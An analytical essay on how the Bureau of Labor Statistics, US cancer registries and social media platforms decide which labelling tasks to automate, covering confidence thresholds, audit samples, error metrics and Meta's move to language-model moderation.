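The order of automation mostly followed the models' accuracy. Nature and part of body, which the early models labelled correctly 88% of the time, came before source (67%) and event (61%). The exception was occupation, which came first with an accuracy of 75%.

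Secondary source was the last label to be automated, and the machine assigned 91% of these codes in the first year. That share is less impressive because most injuries have no secondary source, so "none" is usually the right answer. In tests, a neural network got 85% of secondary sources right but scored only 26 out of 100 on a measure that gives rare codes the same weight as common ones.

New models account for much of the growth. BLS replaced its statistical models with a neural network in 2018, and the share of nature codes assigned automatically rose from 70% to 94% in a year. In 2021 it switched to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and the automated share of event codes reached 95%, up from 73% in 2019.

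### How BLS sets the confidence threshold

*Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Measure, 2019) describes how BLS chooses its confidence threshold. BLS takes 1,000 reports with reference labels and tries every threshold from 0% to 100%. At each one, it uses the model's code where confidence is above the threshold and the original human code elsewhere, then counts how many codes are correct. It chooses the threshold that produces the most correct codes.

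This is the cost rule from the theory section with the cost of a review set to zero. The model assigns a code whenever it is more likely to be right than a person. If people were equally likely to err on every report, the threshold would be about 84% for part of body and 52% for event, because those were the accuracies of the manual process. In practice it would probably be lower, since reports that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too.

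A feature that people code badly therefore gets a low threshold, so the share of codes assigned by machine is poor evidence of accuracy. The machine assigned 93% of event codes in 2022. Even if many of those codes were wrong, the threshold would still be right if people would have made more errors on the same cases.

A sample of 1,000 reports also contains few examples of any rare code. Source alone has about 1,400 possible codes, so the common ones largely determine the threshold. The threshold could be far too low for a rare hazard, and the test would not show it.

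### The 2017 evaluation

Measure tested the neural network on 1,000 expert-coded reports from the 2011 survey and compared its accuracy with that of the codes BLS had originally assigned. Those codes had been through automated consistency checks and reviews at state and national level. The benchmark was therefore BLS's whole manual process, which should be more accurate than a single coder.

| Code | Manual process | Earlier statistical models | Neural network | Fewer errors than the manual process |
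|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 32% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 55% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 48% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% | 37% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% | 35% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | no model | 85.0% | 27% |

The last column averages 39%, which is Measure's estimate of the overall reduction in errors. For event codes, the reduction would mean about 35,000 fewer wrong codes in a year with 200,000 reports.

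A model trained on human codes can be more accurate than the people who assigned them, probably because many human errors are random. One coder picks the wrong kind of fall and another picks the wrong kind of overexertion, and over more than a million training reports these mistakes largely cancel out. The model would still learn mistakes that most coders share.

Using 2011 as the comparison year probably overstates the network's advantage over manual coding. BLS introduced new injury and occupation classifications that year, so its coders had little experience with either. The network learned from reports coded up to 2015, when the coders had much more experience. The reference labels are also uncertain, since the experts agreed on only 70.4% of codes before BLS settled their differences.

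Much of the error in coding events comes from confusing similar codes. When Measure counted only the first two digits, which identify a broad group of events, the manual process was right 82.1% of the time and the network 86.7%. The codes are therefore more reliable for counting how many workers fell than for identifying exactly how they fell.

The level of detail also affects which method looks better. The earlier statistical models beat the manual process on detailed event and source codes but did slightly worse on the broad groups (81.4% against 82.1% for event, and 77.1% against 78.7% for source), though these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. An agency that publishes only broad groups would have had no reason to let those models assign all of its event codes, even though they scored better on the detailed ones.

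### Covid-19 and the retreat of 2020

For the 2020 survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". The average share of cases coded by machine, across the six codes, fell from 85% to 66%.

Such a rule would produce roughly this fall if 20% to 25% of reports mentioned the disease. The machine's share of nature codes would then drop from 94% to between 71% and 75%, and it dropped to 73%. The falls for part of body and secondary source also fit. The machine's share of event codes fell by only seven points, which suggests that it took over more of the other event codes in the same year.

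A keyword rule makes sense for a new disease, because a model's confidence scores are a poor guide to cases unlike its training data.

The rule was broader than necessary, though. Covid did not make a worker's occupation harder to code, yet the machine's share of occupation codes fell by 25 percentage points. This probably wasted little effort, because a person who has to read the report anyway can add the occupation quickly. Keywords also miss some cases, because SOII reports are full of misspellings and an employer might write only that a worker "tested positive".

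BLS could write this rule because everybody knew about covid, but nobody can write a keyword for a hazard they haven't noticed. Measure's 2019 slides recommend holding back a sample of cases and reassessing the system continually to catch such hazards. However, a random sample will catch a new hazard only if the hazard is fairly common. If BLS held back 2% of its reports, a hazard with 100 cases a year would appear in the sample about twice a year.

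BLS then added covid cases to the training data, and the share of all codes assigned automatically reached about 92% in the 2021 and 2022 surveys.

### The new injury classification of 2023

BLS uses the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System for five of the six codes and a separate classification for occupation. In 2023 it introduced a new version of the injury system and left the occupation codes alone. BLS describes how much it changed each part, which can be set against the change in the machine's share:

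| Code | Revision | Machine share in 2022 | Machine share in 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | None | 83% | 89% | +6 |
| Source | Moderate | 92% | 84% | −8 |
| Event | Some significant changes, broad groups mostly kept | 93% | 81% | −12 |
| Part of body | Minor | 95% | 82% | −13 |
| Secondary source | Moderate, with a broader purpose | 94% | 79% | −15 |
| Nature of injury | Substantial reorganisation of traumatic injuries | 95% | 72% | −23 |

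Occupation works as a rough control group. Its codes came from the same reports in the same year. If employers had written vaguer descriptions or BLS had become more cautious about automation in general, the machine's share of occupation codes should have fallen too. It rose, which suggests that the new taxonomy caused the machine's share of the other five codes to fall.

A model trained on old codes can't assign new ones until someone converts its training data. A lookup is enough where BLS merged two codes, as it did for traumatic and non-traumatic pinched nerves. But if BLS split a code, someone has to go back to the report. For example, BLS added a code for wildfires, and an old "fire" code doesn't show whether the fire was a wildfire. Measure warned in 2017 that a new classification might require manual coding again until there was enough new data. When the classification did change,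 the machine still assigned at least 72% of every code.

The comparison cannot prove that the taxonomy was the cause, partly because occupation is not a very good control. Between 2019 and 2022, when neither code had a new taxonomy, the machine's share fell by seven points for occupation and rose by 20 for event, so the two can diverge for other reasons. BLS may also have raised the threshold for the five injury codes, or had people code more reports to create new training data. Either decision would lower the machine's share even if the model assigned the new codes accurately.

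The size of the revision doesn't explain the declines well either. Part of body had only minor changes but fell by more than source. One possible reason is that the new rules link codes. An injury inside the skull, for example, now requires "brain" as the part of body, so uncertainty about the nature of an injury could make the body part uncertain too. The decline for nature of injury is puzzling, because most of its detailed codes stayed the same and BLS mainly rearranged the groups above them.

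A new taxonomy doesn't always reduce automation. According to BLS's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, the occupation codes moved to a new version in 2019. The changes were not extensive, and the share of those codes assigned by machine rose that year from 86% to 90%.

The average share of codes assigned by machine fell from 92% in 2022 to 81% in 2023, which probably understates the extra work, because a person has to open a report if even one of its six codes needs human coding. If low confidence on one code were independent of low confidence on the others, about 60% of reports would have needed no human coding in 2022 and only 28% in 2023. The real percentages are probably higher, since vague reports tend to produce low confidence on several codes at once, but the share of reports that someone had to read may still have grown by many more percentage points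 than the share of codes assigned by hand.

### How cancer registries code pathology reports

The US National Cancer Institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme (SEER) collects data from registries that cover about 48% of the US population. The registries learn of most cancers from pathology reports, in which a pathologist describes a tissue sample in free text. To record a tumour, a registry needs its site (the organ where it began), its histology (the type of cell), its behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and its laterality (left or right).

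The scale of these features varies enormously. Behaviour has four labels and histology has 626, according to Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*. The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory helped to develop the models, and SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a chapter of the manual for registry staff, gives the rules for using them:

1. A model decides whether the report is about a cancer that the registry has to record. If it isn't, the system uses the report to update the patient's follow-up information, and the report then leaves the workflow.
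2. Another model predicts the codes for reportable cancers. It returns one flag for the report as a whole and one for each of five fields: site, subsite (the part of the organ), histology, behaviour and laterality.
3. If the report-wide flag is true, the system accepts the codes.
4. If the report-wide flag is false but the flags for all the necessary fields are true, the system accepts the codes on some of these reports. A random sample goes to people for quality control.
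5. In all other cases, a person codes the report.

Registries can make exceptions by asking that reports with particular combinations of site and histology always go to a person. If the model can identify the organ but not the part of it, the system normally records the part as unspecified, but for seven groups of sites, including the liver, it sends the report to a person.

SEER states that codes accepted under the report-wide flag are more than 97% accurate, both for each field and for all fields combined. The combined standard is much stricter, as the earlier arithmetic for four fields showed. The manual gives no accuracy figure for reports accepted under the field-level flags, where the model is less confident.

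The quality control sample comes only from that less confident group. SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023) gives the sample size as 10% of the group and shows that reports with a true report-wide flag go straight to automatic coding. The sample therefore can't show whether the most confident group still meets the 97% standard. Adding a small random sample from the most confident group would fix this weakness with little extra work.

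### Why most reports still go to people

Ruhl, Adamo and Negoita reported in *Cancer Registry* in 2023 that the model coded 23% to 27% of pathology reports with more than 98% accuracy. In September 2024, when 22 registries had the system, Hanson put the share at about 32%, although a later slide in the same talk repeats the older range. It is unclear how many reports these percentages are based on. Hanson's 32% corresponds to about 270,000 reports, implying a total of roughly 850,000, but Ruhl and colleagues say that 12 registries alone review more than four million reports a year.

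Coverage is low partly because every necessary field has to pass. If each of four fields passed on 75% of reports and the passes were independent, all four would pass on only 32%. Histology is probably the main obstacle. When the production model labelled every report, it got about 79% of histology codes right and did much worse on rare ones.

The models also learn to abstain during training, which works differently from BLS's threshold. In addition to the allowed labels, the model can choose an extra one that means "abstain". If it gives this label a probability $q$, the training penalty for a report is

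$$L = (1-q)\,\ell + a\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary penalty for a poor prediction, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, counting only the allowed labels. $a$ sets the penalty for abstaining. Raising $q$ shrinks the first term and increases the second, so abstaining starts to lower the total when $\ell$ is greater than $a$. With $a = 0.5$, this happens when the right label gets a probability below about 61%. With $a$ close to zero, the model would abstain on nearly everything.

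Abstention can distort early statistics because the model abstains more often on some kinds of cancer than on others. Hanson gives figures for a model, then in testing, that identifies whether a cancer has spread. With a confidence threshold of 0.955, it abstained on 48% of reports of cancers that had spread and 18% of reports of cancers that had not. Cancers that had spread made up 25% of the reports in the data for this task, but they would make up only about 18% of the reports the model labelled.

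This does no lasting harm if people label the remaining reports. But speed is one of the main reasons for automation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that the work helped cut the time between diagnosis and the processing of pathology reports from 22 months to 14, and that the next goal is two months. If a registry published early figures based mainly on automatically coded reports, it would undercount the cancers that are hard for the model to classify. It could avoid this by first having people code a random sample of the remaining reports and then weighting the results.

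### Reports that nobody reads

A wrong histology code stays in the database, where someone may eventually notice it, but a cancer report that the model marks as non-reportable may leave the workflow before anyone reads it. Some registries delete such reports automatically. The software can set aside a random sample of them for quality control, but this is optional.

The pressure to discard reports unread is growing. The minutes of a registry meeting (SEER, 2025) describe rising volumes as more laboratories send all of their reports instead of only those likely to concern cancer. SEER has responded with keyword rules that discard more reports and a tool that lets managers mark whole batches as non-reportable.

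The best evidence about missed cancers comes from Kentucky, where Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 418,166 reports in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*. The state's registry was using a model trained on reports from Seattle, which missed 1.0% of the reportable reports and wrongly flagged 18.3% of the others. A new model trained on Kentucky reports missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged 9.7%.

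Kentucky's registry chose this balance by penalising missed cancers more heavily in training. Without the extra penalty, the new model missed 2.4% of reportable reports and had a false alarm rate of 2.1%. The penalty the registry chose added about six false alarms for every miss it prevented. Doubling it would have added between 30 and 90 false alarms for each further miss prevented. The registry decided against this because its staff could not handle a false alarm rate above 10%.

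The 1.0% figure for the Seattle model is hard to interpret because the model had already discarded about half of the test reports. Hands and colleagues counted all of these as non-reportable because nobody had read them, so any cancer the model had missed among them counted as a correct decision.

A separate check helps to fill this gap. Specialists who had not assigned the original labels reread 600 reports, including 243 that the Seattle model had discarded, and found no reportable cancer in the discarded ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of discarded reports that contain a reportable cancer is about 1.2%. That is reassuring, but it still allows for roughly 2,600 missed reports among the 209,000 discarded in the test, or about 2% of all reportable reports.

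The miss rate also varies widely between cancers. Among reports already linked to a known case, the Kentucky model missed 0.01% of those for breast cancer and 0.05% of those for lung cancer. The highest rates were for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gums. In a sample of 30 apparent misses, only four contained a reportable condition, and all four conditions were rare. The other 26 were mostly labelling errors, so the model's true overall miss rate may be well below 0.3%.

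Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare misses, but running a second model on all the reports that the first one discards would narrow the search. The Kentucky model flagged about 9,600 (4.6%) of the reports that the Seattle model had discarded. It makes sense for reviewers to read those first, along with a small random sample of the rest in case both models miss the same cancers.

Staff can also find misses through other records. Hospitals send registries a separate summary of each cancer case, and death certificates list cancer as a cause of death. If either shows a cancer that the registry didn't know about, staff can check whether an earlier pathology report mentioned it. A registry that deletes discarded reports can't make this check, and would find it harder to investigate changes in its own software. In Kentucky, updates to the program that extracts text from incoming files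 reversed the Seattle model's classification of 1.8% of the reports it had once discarded, although the model had not changed.

### Comparing the two designs

The machine assigned 81% of BLS's codes in 2023, while Hanson's figure for the cancer registries is about 32% of reports. The gap is weak evidence of which models are better, because BLS counts single codes and the registries count whole reports. Under the rough independence assumption used earlier, the machine would have fully coded about 28% of BLS's injury reports in 2023, close to the registries' figure.

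The two programmes also set different standards. BLS requires the machine to be more likely to be right than its own coders, while the registries require at least 97% accuracy. BLS's standard is sensible when manual coding gets nearly half of event codes wrong, since sending these codes to people would make the data worse. But it doesn't assure users of the statistics that the codes are accurate enough for their purposes. The registries' standard does, though it requires a lot of manual work.

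A fixed standard also depends on the quality of the reference labels. *CAT*, a paper on sorting these reports between machines and people, points out that registrars often know things about a patient that the pathology report doesn't contain. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore cases where no one could have found the right code from the report alone.

Judging each code separately suits BLS because most of its tables use only one or two codes at a time. Cancer registries need a complete set of codes to create a case or match a report to an existing one, and a wrong site code could cause one patient's tumour to be recorded as two. A standard that applies to the whole report therefore suits them better.

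BLS could follow the registries by publishing an accuracy figure for the codes it accepts automatically, alongside the share of codes the machine assigns. The registries could accept individual fields, as BLS does, when they need only those, for example to count lung cancers without waiting for the histology.

### Where new training labels come from

The models in both programmes learned from millions of labels that people assigned in their ordinary work. Automation reduces the supply of new human labels. BLS receives 200,000 reports a year, and in 2022 its model assigned 95% of the nature codes, which left about 10,000 for people to assign.

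The remaining human labels are also unrepresentative, because they come mostly from reports that were hard for the model to code. Adding the model's own codes to the training data doesn't solve this, because retraining on them reinforces any consistent mistake, such as filing injuries from a new kind of machine under an old code.

A random sample that people code from scratch is the best remedy, since it can serve as both an audit and a source of training labels, but it can't supply enough examples of rare codes. A 2% sample of BLS's reports would contain about 4,000 a year, or fewer than three on average for each of the 1,400 source codes. An agency also needs to pick out reports likely to involve rare codes. *Deep active learning for classifying cancer pathology reports* studies methods for choosing the reports a model would learn most from. The agency should keep reports chosen this way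 out of its audit, because they would make the error rate look higher than it is.

Human labels are no longer independent of the model once coders see its suggestions. When a cancer report goes to a person, the screen shows up to three of the model's predictions for each field. SEER warns staff that all of them may be wrong, but a busy coder may still choose the top one, and the model could then be trained on its own guess. The quality control sample could have the same problem if coders review it on the same screen. BLS's *Note to Reviewer* describes a planned trial of how suggested codes affect its coders.

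Cancer registries have a source of labels that BLS lacks. Hospital registrars still code each cancer case from the patient's wider records, and the registry can link these codes to the pathology reports. Hanson describes training the model on these case-level labels. As long as hospitals code their cases without help from the same model, registries will continue to receive independent labels even if they automate the processing of all their pathology reports. These labels contain far less information about reports that are not about cancer, so they are of little use for teaching a model which reports to discard.

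Labels also have to reach the developers. In 2023, SEER sent them new training data twice a year, and only from registries that had an agreement with the Oak Ridge laboratory. Corrections were not fed back automatically. A model may therefore adapt slowly to the wording used in other states, and Kentucky's experience with the Seattle model shows how much local wording can matter.

Kentucky's original labels came from single specialists who worked fast and kept any report that might describe cancer. When other specialists reread 300 reports labelled "reportable", they changed 62 of them to "non-reportable". The Kentucky model had marked 61 of those 62 as reportable, so it had apparently learned the original specialists' caution. The heavy penalty for missed cancers would also have made it more likely to mark reports as reportable. Hands and colleagues also found in early experiments that the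 model did better when they left out reports that only a machine had labelled, even though this removed many examples.

An agency therefore has a reason to keep experienced coders after automation, beyond the reports they handle each day. When BLS introduced its new injury classification, the share of nature codes that people had to assign rose from 5% to 28%. At 200,000 reports a year, that is an increase from about 10,000 codes to 56,000. The coders also had to learn the new definitions before their work could be used to train the model.

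## Content moderation: automation by type of violation

Social media platforms make far more labelling decisions than the injury and cancer programmes. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation actions that eight large platforms reported to the European Union in the second half of 2025. People can't make that many decisions by hand, so platforms automate heavily and have to choose which types of violation to handle without human review. Each type is a feature, usually a yes-or-no label on every post.

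### How a platform routes a post

The details vary between platforms, but a typical sequence looks like this:

1. Software compares each new image or video with a bank of files that reviewers have already judged to break the rules, and removes any match.
2. Classifiers score the post separately for each type of violation, such as nudity, spam or hate speech.
3. If a score is high enough, the platform acts automatically. It may remove the post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. If all the scores are low, the post stays up.
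4. Posts with scores in between go into a queue for human reviewers, along with many of the posts that users report. Platforms tend to put the most harmful and fastest-spreading posts first.
5. The platform tells the user what it has done, and the user can appeal.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, long divided moderation roughly between AI and human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes AI that detected spam and abuse at scale, and contractors from companies such as Accenture who reviewed posts by hand. By 2025, Meta was using large language models to remove posts from the human review queue if they were very unlikely to break the rules, according to NPR (2025). The models now also make many of the decisions that contractors used to make.

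This makes percentages of "automated review" easy to misread. Suppose older classifiers settle 900 of 1,000 suspicious posts and people review the other 100. If a language model handles 50 of those 100, the automated share of all decisions rises only from 90% to 95%. If it handles 90 of them, the share rises by just nine points, to 99%, but the number of posts people review falls from 100 to 10. Those 100 also include the posts the older classifiers found hardest, so a good record on the other 900 is weak evidence about how the language model will do.

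### Why types of violation differ

Copies of known violating images are the easiest to moderate automatically, because a person has already judged the image and the software only has to recognise it. But one wrong entry in the bank of known images can cause many wrong removals. In 2022 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man. A reviewer had wrongly added it to Meta's bank, and the software then removed it wherever people had posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

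Spam and scams leave evidence in account behaviour, which machines can track better than people can. Meta (2026) gives the example of someone who logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest a stolen account. Scammers change their methods, though, so an audit sample from the spring may be a poor guide to how well a classifier performs in the autumn.

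Nudity is mostly visible in the image itself, and people largely agree on what it looks like. Classifiers make their mistakes on nudity that the rules allow as an exception. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed them in that context.

Much of the evidence needed to judge hate speech, satire and local political speech lies outside the post. The same slur can be an insult, a quotation from someone the writer is criticising, or a joke between people it is normally used against. A reviewer may need to know who is speaking, whom they mean and what happened in their town the day before. A stronger model helps only if the platform supplies this context or the model's training data covered the place. People also disagree more about these labels, so it is harder to define a correct decision. When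 Omar and colleagues tested models with a standard prompt, none could replace a human labeller in rating the severity of hate speech.

| Type of violation | Where most of the evidence is | Typical mistake | Reasonable starting tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of known images | In the file | One wrong entry removes every copy | Automated, with checks on the bank |
| Spam and scams | In the behaviour of accounts and links | Missing a new method | Automated, with frequent audits |
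| Nudity | In the image | Removing medical or artistic images | Mixed |
| Threats | In the words and the relationship | Taking a joke between friends literally | Mixed, with experts on all plausible threats |
| Hate speech, satire, local politics | Largely outside the post | Removing criticism, missing coded abuse | Expert, until tests in that language support more |

These tiers are a starting point, because under the cost rule a platform should also consider the harm a mistake does. It might remove a suspected image of child abuse on weaker evidence than it would need for a political cartoon. The broad categories can also be misleading. Whether a post is "sexually suggestive" is a matter of degree, even though the category sounds close to nudity, and TikTok's system saved far less human labour there than on inappropriate promotion. A platform can make a type of violation easier to automate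 by rewriting the policy to depend less on context, but the new policy may then cover the wrong posts.

Language matters as much as the type of violation. A model may detect hate speech well in English but badly in Amharic, because its training data contains fewer Amharic examples and less Amharic slang. A platform should therefore choose a tier for each type of violation in each language.

### Meta's move to language models in 2026

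Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI systems for moderation "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. The AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would write the policies, train and test the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI will take the lead only when it consistently outperforms the existing systems in all of the company's tests.

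Neither document assigns hate speech, satire or political speech to automated or human review. Meta reserves "the most complex, high-impact decisions" for people, but it doesn't list which types of violation count as complex.

The early test results have the same gap. Meta reported that its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. An anti-phishing system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. These results all concern scams, impersonation and sexual content, where one would expect AI to do well. Only the solicitation result covers both missed violations and mistakes. The phishing result doesn't include a false alarm count, and user reports could have fallen partly because users reported fewer of the impersonations they saw.

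The change has been faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced half of all human reviews. By the end of 2026, they are expected to handle nine out of ten reviews for certain types of content. The newspaper's sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year and said Meta wanted the money for its AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the reason. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the company points to quality instead, and the new models are supposed to handle satire and changing language better than older classifiers.

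Meta's main evidence is two averages. The company told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations (statement reproduced in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The 13% is a relative reduction, so if 9% of human removals were wrong, the new rate would be about 7.8%. That is a real gain at Meta's scale, but much smaller than the 60% reduction for sexual solicitation. If the two tests are comparable, some other types must have improved by less than 13% or become worse.

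Meta employees gave a very different picture in the Guardian's report of 25 November 2026, anonymously calling the change "a mess". As Harrison Dupré summarises their accounts, the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up. Some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff (Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) puts it at a half or a third), and one employee found that teams they tried to reach no longer existed. Users who lost a post or an account found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse the decision, even if they knew somebody at the company.

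These accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistake the systems make, but they don't reliably show how often, because the employees gave no error rates and people who deal with complaints see failures far more often than successes. Still, the employees know things that outsiders don't, and the weaknesses they name are the ones we would predict from the types of violation.

### What an average across types and languages can hide

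Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of test posts and the AI makes 870, which is 13% fewer. The total could break down like this:

| Type of violation | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| Nudity | 100 | 70 | −30% |
| Hate speech and satire | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| All types | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

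In this invented example, a platform that looked only at the last row would automate everything and double its mistakes on political satire. Problems in a single language are even easier to miss in the average. If posts in one language accounted for 1% of all mistakes, doubling those mistakes would raise the total by only 1%.

If the test posts resemble the real mix and the reference labels are sound, the average shows that the total number of wrong decisions should fall, but not which users the remaining errors will affect. Human mistakes are more scattered, but a model that misreads a dialect word is likely to do so in every post that uses it, so the same group of users repeatedly loses posts. Infobae reports that the employees told the Guardian that each AI failure reaches more users because AI acts so much faster than a person.

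Infobae notes that the published accounts also omit how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake and which languages the tests covered. Meta does say that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible benchmark only if those reviewers know the language and local politics of the posts in the test.

Meta's condition for deployment, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard for injury codes, is relative to the existing method, so it is weakest where that method is bad. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and the new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. In a language that had almost no moderation before, a poor model can easily beat the existing method, but it may also remove legitimate posts that would previously have been left up. Covering a language only means that the system runs on posts in it, so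 Meta would need to add an absolute standard, such as a maximum share of wrong removals in each language.

### Error rates that platforms have to publish

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language and publish how many human moderators they have for each language. Readers can use the staffing figures to check part of what Meta's employees say about depleted teams.

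The Act doesn't prescribe a single way to measure errors. Its text requires accuracy figures for each language but not for each type of violation, so a single rate for Polish can hide differences between spam and hate speech, just as a global rate can.

The best measure of wrong removals is precision (here, the share of removals that experts uphold), estimated from a blind audit sample. Meta publishes a similar measure, enforcement precision. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), this averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong.

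These averages pool human and automated decisions, all languages and all types of violation. If 90% of removals were for spam and similar violations, with a precision of 95%, and the other 10% were for hate speech, with a precision of 55%, the overall precision would be 91%. Facebook's figure is therefore compatible both with a system that is equally precise for every type of violation and with one that gets almost half of its hate speech removals wrong.

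Meta has also published a much smaller error figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced that quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that it removed less than 0.1% wrongly. This is consistent with a precision of about 91%, because precision is the share of removals that were correct, while the 0.1% is a share of everything users posted, including billions of harmless posts. Precision is the more relevant figure for a user whose post has been removed. Even 0.1% can be a lot of posts, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

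Averages over time can also hide brief failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period". If mistakes doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%.

Precision doesn't account for violations that a platform misses. To estimate those, Meta samples what people see and reports prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models for the decline. This is some of the best public evidence for the new systems, and it again concerns explicit content. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

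Measured prevalence depends on the people who label the sample. Instagram's figure for nudity appeared to rise in late 2025 partly because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers. Meta has said that it will also start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, any kind of abuse they don't recognise will be missing from both the removals and the prevalence estimate. Having people independently label a sample would prevent this.

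Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms record each moderation action, but Trujillo and colleagues point out that the records don't identify the posts, so researchers can't relabel them. The records are also unreliable. For the second half of 2025, the first period under the EU's new standard templates, all eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and half of X's records arrived more than 30 days after the decision. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million.

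It isn't even clear which decisions are automated. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported a great deal of fully automated moderation in their own reports, but described their actions in the database as not fully automated. Part of the difficulty may be how "automated" is defined. If a person judges one image and software then removes 10,000 copies, a platform could count that as 10,000 automated decisions or as none. Figures for a single service can also include data from other services. Meta warns in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) that it could not always separate Instagram's data from the rest.

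Better figures would require relatively little labelling. The 24 official EU languages and ten types of violation make 240 combinations. Labelling 300 random removals for each would take 72,000 labels, or about one for every 9,000 actions that the eight platforms reported in half a year. This would put a precision of 90% within about 3.4 percentage points either way. Some combinations of a small language and a rare violation may have fewer than 300 removals, but experts could then check all of them.

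### Why overturned appeals are a biased measure

Users point out errors, which gives platforms a cheaper way to find them. The share of decisions that a platform reverses on appeal depends partly on who appeals and how well the platform handles appeals, so it is not a reliable measure of the error rate.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 9% of the removals are wrong. Of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Of the users who did break the rules, 5% appeal, and 5% of those appeals succeed by mistake.

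| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 180 | 455 | 635 |
| Overturned | 144 | 23 | 167 |

The true error rate is 9%, but the platform could correctly report that it overturned 1.7% of its removals, and a critic could correctly report that it overturned 26% of the appeals.

The bias also changes over time. If the platform hid the appeal button and half as many people in each group appealed, overturned removals would fall to about 0.8% even though its decisions were no better. An AI assistant that made appeals easier, like the one Meta introduced in March, would have the opposite effect. Comparisons between languages are also unreliable, because users may give up if they can't read the form or don't expect anyone to understand their explanation. And if the same model decides both the removal and the appeal, it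 will tend to repeat its mistakes, which lowers the measured error rate.

Appeals to outside bodies are an even more selective sample of moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube among the services it covers. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. People bring disputes only when they feel strongly that the platform was wrong, so the 70% figure can't be applied to all reported hate speech. The reversals, about 980 in total, do show that platforms leave up hate speech that breaks their own rules, while Meta's employees complain mostly of wrong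 removals. A single confidence threshold can't fix both problems, because moving it to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

Appeals are most useful for detecting problems. When 98% of the appeals about one cartoon succeed, the platform can tell that something is wrong with its bank of images, even without an unbiased error rate. It should look for clusters of successful appeals by image, phrase, language and policy, and use random samples to estimate how common errors are.

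### Legal limits that hold whatever the accuracy

The Digital Services Act allows a platform to fully automate its first moderation decision, but the user must then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. These requirements apply regardless of the model's error rate.

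The law lets a platform put a type of violation in the automated tier, but the platform must involve a human whenever a user objects. This is a reasonable safeguard against a model confirming its own mistakes, but it helps only people who complain. In the example above, users never appealed 720 of the 900 wrong removals.

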